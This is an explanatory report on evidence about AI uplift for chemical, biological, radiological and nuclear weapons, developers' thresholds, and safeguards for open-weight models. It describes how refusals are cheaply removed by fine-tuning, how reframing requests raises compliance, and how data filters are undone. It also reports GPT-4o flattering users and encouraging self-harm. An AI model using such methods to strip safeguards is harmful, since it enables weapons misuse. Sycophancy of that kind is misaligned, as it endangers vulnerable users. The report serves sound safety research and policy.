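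Tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising, also matters. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models lost some confidence in them, while the people without became more convinced that a model would have helped. People's beliefs about how much AI would have helped them are therefore poor evidence of uplift, which matters for how developers reach their verdicts.

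Tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything, though. Keeping cells alive depends on careful technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. The models did badly at analysing genetic sequences and recommending the right components, which sounds like a more natural task for a computer. They often gave wrong answers, so although their users ordered supplies sooner, they didn't order the correct ones any more often.

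Better models and software tools can fix errors in analysis, which is one reason to think that results from 2025 understate what newer models can do. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found that models could search online databases for the genetic data they needed, though they still struggled to assemble a complete design. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), notes that a model can do more when software lets it plan and use other programs. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

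Some of developers' newer tests measure what a model can do without a person, whereas the earlier trials measured a person asking for advice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can predict the outcome of unpublished experiments, and an outside firm's test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself in simulation.

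The 2025 figures don't establish how large the change is. Even a model that never gives a wrong sequence can't give a beginner manual skill, and the laboratory trial left out the obstacles of getting materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real project would face. On the other hand, a real attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks. The same review reports mixed evidence on laboratory tasks and still describes a lack of practical skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

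### Information, skill and material

The value of a model's information also depends on the weapon. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, compared all four CBRN types in one study. They recruited 527 non-experts, gave them fictional scenarios and had them write attack plans, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and others with only a search engine. Some people wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

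The researchers counted a rise in score as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Reviewers still judged that between 19% and 69% of the plans written or revised with the model, depending on the weapon, reflected expert-level instruction. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without improving the plans much more than a search engine would.

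For chemical weapons, 69% of these plans met that expert standard, but their science was no better than the internet group's. Most likely, the relevant information was already available and execution was the main obstacle. The model seemed to improve the practical, non-scientific side of revised chemical plans, but not enough to satisfy the rule.

In biology, the obstacle appears to be a lack of both knowledge and skill. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains in the other written trials. They tested a single unnamed model, which may have been weaker at biology, and they scored whole plans instead of answers to separate questions. The laboratory evidence also indicates that a good plan is only part of the work. Biology is probably still the field where better advice could matter most, because many of a novice's failures come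 from problems that an experienced colleague could diagnose.

Nuclear weapons offer the clearest case of an obstacle that information doesn't remove. The nuclear scenario in Gupta and colleagues' study concerned acquiring nuclear material and moving it across a border, not designing a weapon, and the model did not materially help. This fits OpenAI's view that the need for classified expertise and the need for scarce materials are both obstacles. Even a model that could work out much of the missing physics would not make the materials easier to get.

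Nobody carried out these plans, so the reviewers' scores are informed guesses. In response to the study, Amazon added training and filters aimed at the radiological weakness, tested again by the same method and reported that the model no longer exceeded its limits. This is close to the comparison needed to show that a safeguard is meaningful, although it covers only written plans by novices.

Amazon's account of the other three weapon types is less convincing. Krishna and colleagues describe a study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants, which also found uplift only for radiological weapons. They took the low results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems worked. But without scores for an unguarded version, the low results could equally mean that the model couldn't have helped much anyway.

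### How a developer reaches a verdict

Most large developers publish a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protections. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with the model's help, so a model can improve people's plans and remain well below it. Anthropic sets the lower of its thresholds, CB-1, at meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. Because the wording differs, a model could easily reach Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's on the same trial results.

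Some policies are too vague for this kind of comparison. James Zhang examined the policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that three developers (Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) didn't describe the weapons-seeker they had in mind. Others used labels such as "low to medium resourced actors" without defining the boundaries.

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons with the potential for much greater harm, and the people it covers include moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A trial with novices therefore provides little evidence about whether a model crosses it. The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists expert red teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests relevant to CB-1, but only one automated test relevant to CB-2. Anthropic's judgment on the higher threshold therefore depends largely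 on specialists' assessments of the model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report, so conclusions from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. In November the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

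*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release, quotes some of the evidence. Teams that included experts used the model on demanding research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have completed the task within the 16-hour limit without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly made errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant research and overrating the novelty of small changes.

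The low feasibility scores are the best support for Anthropic's verdict. The figures on time saved are less reliable because they estimate what would have happened without the model, and the Massachusetts trial showed that participants' impressions of this can be unreliable. Still, the figures suggest that the model saves experts a great deal of work, which could matter to a weapons team even if the model contributes no original ideas.

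Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but criticizes the process. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without making clear what result would have changed it. Because each model scores a little higher than the last, he also isn't convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Anthropic could partly address the first complaint by setting a rule before it sees the results, as Gupta and colleagues did. For instance, it could name a feasibility score that would trigger stronger protections. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept to it.

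The second question is harder to answer. A jump might come from the model itself, in which case careful testing before release has a reasonable chance of detecting it. It might also come months later, if someone finds a way around the model's usual mistakes, perhaps by connecting it to better tools or having a specialist check its work. No test before release can measure a technique that nobody has invented yet. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the filters in response, but a developer that has published the weights cannot.

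## What happens to refusals when users can alter the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the outer safeguards that protect a hosted model. It then relies mostly on refusal training, which anyone with the skill to alter a model can usually undo quickly.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities, deletes old ones or merely changes which ones it uses. This is hard to tell with a commercial model because nobody has a full list of its abilities. So they studied very small artificial models, including some with an ability they had built in by hand.

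One of these models could count how often a particular letter appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using examples in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every example has three more b's than a's, the model can find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding three. It can answer every fine-tuning example correctly without learning to count b's, but it gives the wrong answer when the difference isn't three. If the original ability is a function f, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small function that fine-tuning added. Jain and colleagues call g a "wrapper".

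The original ability remains under the wrapper. When the researchers removed the wrapper, the model could do its old task again, and a little further training also revived abilities that had seemed to be gone. If refusals work in the same way, the model can still answer a question about chemistry, but a wrapper replaces the answer with a polite refusal. The researchers warned that someone could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

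Counting letters is very different from chemistry, and even the most realistic models in the study had learned only from simple children's stories. Still, later work on full-sized models has mostly had similar results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make safeguards last, including "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a finished model forget a subject. It reports that hostile training has consistently undone even the best safety training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

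Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can have this effect. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to radiology could therefore weaken the model's refusals to help with weapons without anyone noticing.

Some researchers have tried to make models tamper-resistant, so that their safeguards take much more effort to remove. They often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have held for only several hundred training steps when other teams tested them. One likely reason is that designers train each defence against a narrow range of alterations, and a defence that withstands one kind can fail against another. Methods that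 last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers have little reason to use them.

The number of training steps a safeguard withstands isn't a very good measure of protection. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A method that lasted ten times as long as today's best might therefore delay an attacker by less than an hour, unless suitable training material was hard to get, and nobody has settled whether it is. They also accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance can at best make safeguards harder to remove, so the useful measure would be the money, time and skill that removal takes.

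### What each form of access leaves in place

How much users can alter a model depends on the access the developer gives them. Most people have only a chat window. Programmers can use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, and others publish the weights.

| Form of access | Refusals trained into the model | Filters around the model | Monitoring and bans | Fixes and withdrawal |
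|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Remain, but jailbreaks can defeat them | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| API | Remain, but jailbreaks can defeat them | Remain if the company runs them on this route | Remain, though the company sees less of the final use | Remain |
| Fine-tuning service | Users may weaken or remove them | Remain, and can also screen training examples | Remain | Remain |
| Downloaded weights | Users can remove them cheaply | Users can switch them off | None | No effect on existing copies |

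Fine-tuning services are an awkward case because the company keeps the weights but lets customers influence them. Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden a hosted model's refusals this way, and reliably spotting disguised harmful training examples is still an unsolved problem. But the company can still filter what the altered model writes, and it can delete the model if something goes wrong.

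The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals from models whose weights users have downloaded, and the developer cannot recall those copies. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

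UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that developers can still slow an open-weight model's spread by halting downloads, and that filters supplied with the weights can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. These measures may help against someone who acts on impulse, but they do little against anyone willing to work for an afternoon on getting around them.

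Not everyone who downloads a model can alter it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor, from ordinary users who change nothing to groups with the resources of an AI developer. Fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that only well-resourced actors can do it. But once one capable group has altered a model, it can publish the copy for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

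Under the working definitions, a refusal that a novice could never remove is still symbolic if the novice can download a copy of the model without it. The model's size may offer some protection, since a novice is unlikely to own the hardware to run a very large one, but someone else could run the altered copy and sell access to it.

Hosting a model and keeping its weights private lets a company add protection, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute defeated the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended hosted models, but about as fast as those of some less well-defended hosted models.

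### What a refusal test can show about an open model

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a large outside test of refusals. The organisation, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models, some hosted and some open-weight. Each prompt was a single question in English.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so judging each answer by its first line alone would have given a refusal rate of 72%. The organisation judged that about a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

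The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. When the testers changed the stated reason for a request but not its technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This suggests that many refusals depend more on how a request is presented than on what the answer would contain, as one would expect of a superficial safeguard.

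Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because the testers asked each question once and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. That is a reasonable description of how often models comply, since a real user can ask again, but it is less clear that the results are a floor for harm. The testers judged the text of the answers and did not measure whether anyone could carry them out, and many of the prompts had nothing to do with CBRN weapons.

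A more basic limitation of refusal tests for open-weight models is that they measure the model before anyone alters it. The sample included two open models from which someone had already removed the safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The original model's refusal rate makes little difference to a person using such a copy. It does help predict how the model will respond to casual users, who don't alter it.

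This also helps explain why the organisation found that "open versus closed was not the dividing line". Open-weight models generally keep their refusals until somebody removes them, so a test of unaltered models wouldn't show the main difference between open and closed models.

Governments have begun testing open-weight models too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left up to 11 days in which an outside finding could have changed the plan. The study focused on hacking, so it isn't evidence about the weapons discussed here.

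### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried a more direct method in 2025, before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, while determined attackers may use an altered one. To simulate such attackers, they trained a copy of their own model to stop refusing, and further copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

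In the earlier notation, refusals are supposed to lower an attacker's chance of success from U, the chance with the unguarded model, to G. If the attacker can remove the refusals, G rises back to U and the safeguard achieves nothing. The developer then has to show that U is close to N, the chance without any model. Further training can also add skills and raise the attacker's chance above U, so the developer has to show that this higher chance is close to N too.

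Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to gather specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Spelling this out helps, because "worst case" could otherwise mean anything from a student with a laptop to a state laboratory. James Zhang argues that testers should specify the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial, and proposes six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers several of these but sets no time limit.

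After the model was altered, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Anyone who had tested only the released version could have concluded that it lacked information about the subject.

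The results on ability were more reassuring. OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below "High", its threshold for meaningful help to novices. Altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models without advancing the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

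The argument is roughly that altered gpt-oss is no better than o3, and o3 is below the threshold, so altered gpt-oss is below it too. This reasoning is sound, but the two models' SecureBio scores are almost the same, so the conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The tests also measured the models' answers, which the laboratory trials showed to be a poor guide to how people perform with a model's help.

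It is also hard to know whether OpenAI's researchers found the worst case. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. Specialised training seems to have added comparatively little, either because the model was close to its limit or because the training wasn't good enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. When a red team finds nothing, it is similarly unclear whether there was nothing to find or the team's methods were too weak. This result is still stronger than most, because the attackers had OpenAI's own training methods and a large budget.

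The researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they understated what an attacker could already get elsewhere and made gpt-oss seem to add more than it did. That flaw probably worked against OpenAI, but the company also designed the test, chose the comparisons and decided what to do about the result.

Comparing each release with the models already available also lets small increases in dangerous capability add up, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hypothetical rule allowed a release if it beat the best existing open model by no more than three points on some dangerous test. Five releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best score by 15 points. Developers therefore also need a limit that doesn't depend on other models.

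Support for this kind of testing is now broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-case tests before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among the priorities for open-weight models. UK AISI calls them a crucial step, and Tse and colleagues consider them necessary. These endorsements are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on several of the documents. Stephen Casper and Oskar Galeev, for example, were both lead writers of the Singapore report. But the supporters include the Chinese company Z.AI, an open-weight developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues and would have to pay for the tests.

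Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a worst-case test of this kind before release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still act on them. It doesn't replace a worst-case test, because testing the model with its safeguards in place may reveal little about what an altered copy could do.

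Even a good worst-case test gets out of date. People can still download gpt-oss and train it with data and methods that OpenAI didn't have in August 2025, and the company can't withdraw the model if a new test gives a worse result. A longer-lasting safeguard would have to limit what the weights contain. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

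## Is it safer to leave dangerous material out of the training data?

Refusals are fragile because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning it, so that someone who removes the refusals gets little useful information. If filtering works, a developer can promise that the model lacks the knowledge to help.

Testing this is expensive because researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on all the text and one on the filtered text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

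### How the filter works

The training set held hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read and too many for a large model to check at a reasonable price. The researchers therefore built a filter with two stages:

1. A keyword screen searches every document for specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 scientific papers on sensitive subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks. This clears about 92% of them.
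2. A classifier, itself a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. The filter drops any document that scores above a set threshold.

A word like "pathogen" appears in both weapons research and hospital leaflets, so the first stage flags a lot of harmless text. The second stage, a classifier, is meant to recognize that text and keep it in the training data. The classifier read only about one document in twelve, so it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

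The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered text, repeating some of it so that every model trained on the same amount. The unfiltered model gave them an unguarded version for comparison, which many tests of safeguards lack.

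In practice, the keyword screen affected the training data of the two main filtered models more than the classifier did. The long first phase of training excluded every document the screen had flagged, or 8.4% of the total, for both models. The classifier restored documents for only one model, in a short final phase, where it returned almost half of what the screen had flagged.

To measure what the models knew, the team used harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods, reasoning that a model that can't answer these won't know more dangerous things either. In the public version of this test, each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a stricter version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

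The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though some safeguards added after training lowered the score further. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The study is good evidence that filtering reduces what a model knows, but weaker evidence that it reduces what a person can do with the model's help, because nobody in the study used the models for a task. A trial like the one in Massachusetts, with one group using a filtered model and another using an unfiltered version of it, would come much closer to showing whether filtering limits what people can do.

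Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, covering all four CBRN weapon types, and found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to remove.

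Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a good filter. A large model working from written instructions was the most accurate classifier they tested on artificial documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on dangerous subjects rose slightly. They suspect the artificial documents didn't resemble real ones closely enough.

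### How long the ignorance lasts

For an open-weight model, filtering also has to remain effective after users modify the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific text about the filtered-out subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The team estimated that they were more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

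The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing new about the sensitive subjects, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. Ordinary users would therefore be unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training, equivalent to less than five hours out of a year. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100, and they treat this as the price of undoing the filter completely. The filtered models hadn't caught up by the end of the test, so the real price may be higher, but probably not high enough to stop anyone who can do the work.

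O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the training material is expensive. The papers and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, even though the content was fairly harmless. They expect a dangerous collection to be harder to assemble because it would take expertise. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the material has to be. The expense would protect the model only until one group had paid it and shared the result.

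Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary attached. With the summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's handling of a chosen subject, worked better here because it left models unable to use the summary even when it contained the answer. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best protection, but no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

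The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the sensitive subjects. This didn't help, and the models' scores on the proxy questions often went up. They suspect that any text resembling biology made the models better at guessing, a reminder that these questions are a rough measure.

### Protein models are a harder case

The UK AI Security Institute's verdict that filtering was "not necessarily durable" came from the study by Maiwald and colleagues, who work at the institute, the University of Oxford and SecureBio, among others. A protein language model learns from the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a text model learns from words. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training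 data.

Filtering out viral proteins mainly limited what the models learned about those proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from the same growth, though they gained 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% range from 13% to 60%, and much of the effect came from a single family of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues call the filter "moderately effective", which seems about right.

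But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, performance recovered almost entirely. The computing cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones, so cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

This is consistent with the results for text, because the two teams tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after a fixed amount of training, while Maiwald and colleagues continued until the filtered models had caught up. The computing costs are also similar, at under $80 for the protein model and an estimated $100 or less for the text model.

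The clearest difference is in the training material. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, already sorted and in the form the model needs, so Maiwald and colleagues' estimate reasonably excludes the cost of finding them. Useful text about a weapons subject is scattered, uneven in quality and hard for a non-specialist to judge. The users also differ, because a protein model is mainly useful to specialists, who are more likely than novices to know how to fine-tune one.

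Protein data should be easier to filter than text in one respect. Every sequence is labeled with the organism it comes from, so a filter can find nearly all the viral ones. Text has no such labels, and a dangerous fact may appear in a news story or halfway through a lecture on something else.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to deal with those scattered facts. Their filter removes a single sentence about food poisoning from an article about greenhouse farming and keeps the rest, whereas a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard the entire article. Small fragments can matter. For example, an early language model trained on English documents picked up some French from the occasional quoted phrase.

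They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out individual words, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth. On questions from medical exams, both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance.

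When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text, the word-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning. The figure of 7,000 does not measure how much harder the filter is to undo. Filtering did much better than unlearning here, but unlearning is a weak safeguard.

They also addressed the reasonable worry that a model can't refuse a dangerous question if it doesn't recognise one. After the same refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary ones. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones.

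The weak point of filtering is the accuracy of the classifier, which still mislabelled about 11% of words in its test set. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but then the model gets worse at everything else.

| Study | What the filter removed | Largest model | Result before fine-tuning | Result after fine-tuning |
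|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Chance level on the stricter test | Still below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Text related to CBRN weapons | Not published | 30.8%, down from 33.7% (chance is 25%) | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | 1.8 billion parameters | Near chance on medical exams | 13 times as much text needed as after unlearning |
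| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion parameters | Worse on viral proteins, almost unchanged on others | Almost full recovery for under $80 |

The studies that report model sizes used models far smaller than the ones people worry about. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What developers have done in released models

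Several developers say they filter their training data, but they publish very little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss mentions removing harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that had mentioned such efforts explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies also keep quiet because of competition and copyright risks.

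The filter evidently didn't leave gpt-oss ignorant in practice, because the altered copy in OpenAI's worst-case test, which had a web browser, still outscored human experts on biological threats. The filter may still have reduced the model's knowledge, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without an unfiltered version to compare. The experiment with attached summaries also suggests that a browser would help.

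The word "filtering" can also mislead readers into assuming that a model knows less about weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the categories it lists are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work.

Moonshot has published the most useful figures for a large released model, although they concern hacking. In October 2026 the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Few developers publish this comparison,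 which is the right one for judging such measures.

But the effect was modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%. Without the measures, the new model would have gained about 57 points, and the measures removed fewer than 10 of them, or about a sixth. This may be partly because of how Moonshot built the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training added, and leaving data out of the later stages can't remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking skills also overlap heavily with ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

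Developers of biology models have been more open about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers removed large amounts of viral data before training Evo 2, which works with genomes, and ESM3-open, which works with proteins. This made ESM3-open's predictions about viral proteins substantially worse but hardly affected its other predictions. Another team later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how the fine-tuned model compares with an unfiltered Evo 2, because no unfiltered version exists.

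### The cost to legitimate biology

Weapons developers and vaccine researchers may want the same knowledge, and filtering removes it for both. *Deep Ignorance* reports almost no harm to useful knowledge, but its tests would have missed some harm. It measured ordinary biology with school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with the subjects the filter was meant to remove. The study would therefore have counted it as a success if a filtered model became useless to a virologist.

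The other text experiments showed the same tension. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter hurt chemistry and biology most, though the loss was too small to detect at the setting they chose. Rathi and Radford's model lost a little biology knowledge along with the medical knowledge. These models were too weak for scientists to rely on, and a leading model has more knowledge to lose.

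Protein data can be filtered more precisely. In a comparison by Maiwald and colleagues, a narrow filter that removed 0.11% of the entries achieved nearly two-thirds of the effect of a broad one that removed 4.8%. Even the broad filter had little effect on the model's ability to predict non-viral proteins.

The developer of a hosted model could avoid many of the drawbacks of filtering by offering two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model on the material that was left out, which costs much less than training another model from scratch. An attacker would do essentially the same thing to a filtered open-weight model, except that the developer already has the data.

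Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another approach, developed with the research company AE Studio. When the model trains on virology, for example, only a separate set of artificial neurons learns from it, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The developer can later delete those neurons or keep them for a vetted laboratory. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting them worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

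The developer of an open-weight model has no good way to offer both a filtered version and a fuller one, because anyone can download the fuller one once it is public. A strict filter would therefore also affect the biologists who depend on open models.

### Could a model rebuild what the filter removed?

A reader of O'Brien's online summary of the study objected that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics might work out the missing knowledge for itself. This objection applies to every kind of filtering. The model would use the same reasoning that makes it useful for other tasks, so a developer couldn't remove that ability without making the model less useful.

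The experiments so far give little sign that larger models can fill in what filtering removes. In both the medical and the protein study, filtering hurt larger models more than smaller ones. The protein models mostly had to train on a family of viruses to become good at it. In one partial exception, further training on permitted, non-viral data recovered some of the lost ability, though the unfiltered model gained more from the same data.

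But none of these models could reason through a long problem, so they are a poor guide to models that can. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse at larger sizes, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. The agents that solved unpublished physics problems show how much a current model can work out from public equations. Biology is probably harder to reconstruct, because so much of it consists of experimental results, but that protection may weaken if models learn to predict them.

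A model can also look up material that was left out of its training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought this mattered little, because anyone with a search engine could read the same documents without a model. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position, saying the argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. Models now work as agents that can find documents, read them and act on them, and O'Brien, though an experienced programmer, still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of them. O'Brien worries that the 2025 paper made filtering look too good, and expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but not as models improve.

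That argument is persuasive about looking things up, a weakness the study's own experiment had already shown. The comparison with programming is weaker, because a coding agent can run a program and see at once whether it works, whereas someone in a laboratory may wait days to find out that a step has failed, and may not know why. A filter could therefore remain useful against novices in biology for longer than Moonshot's did in hacking, although no trial has tested this.

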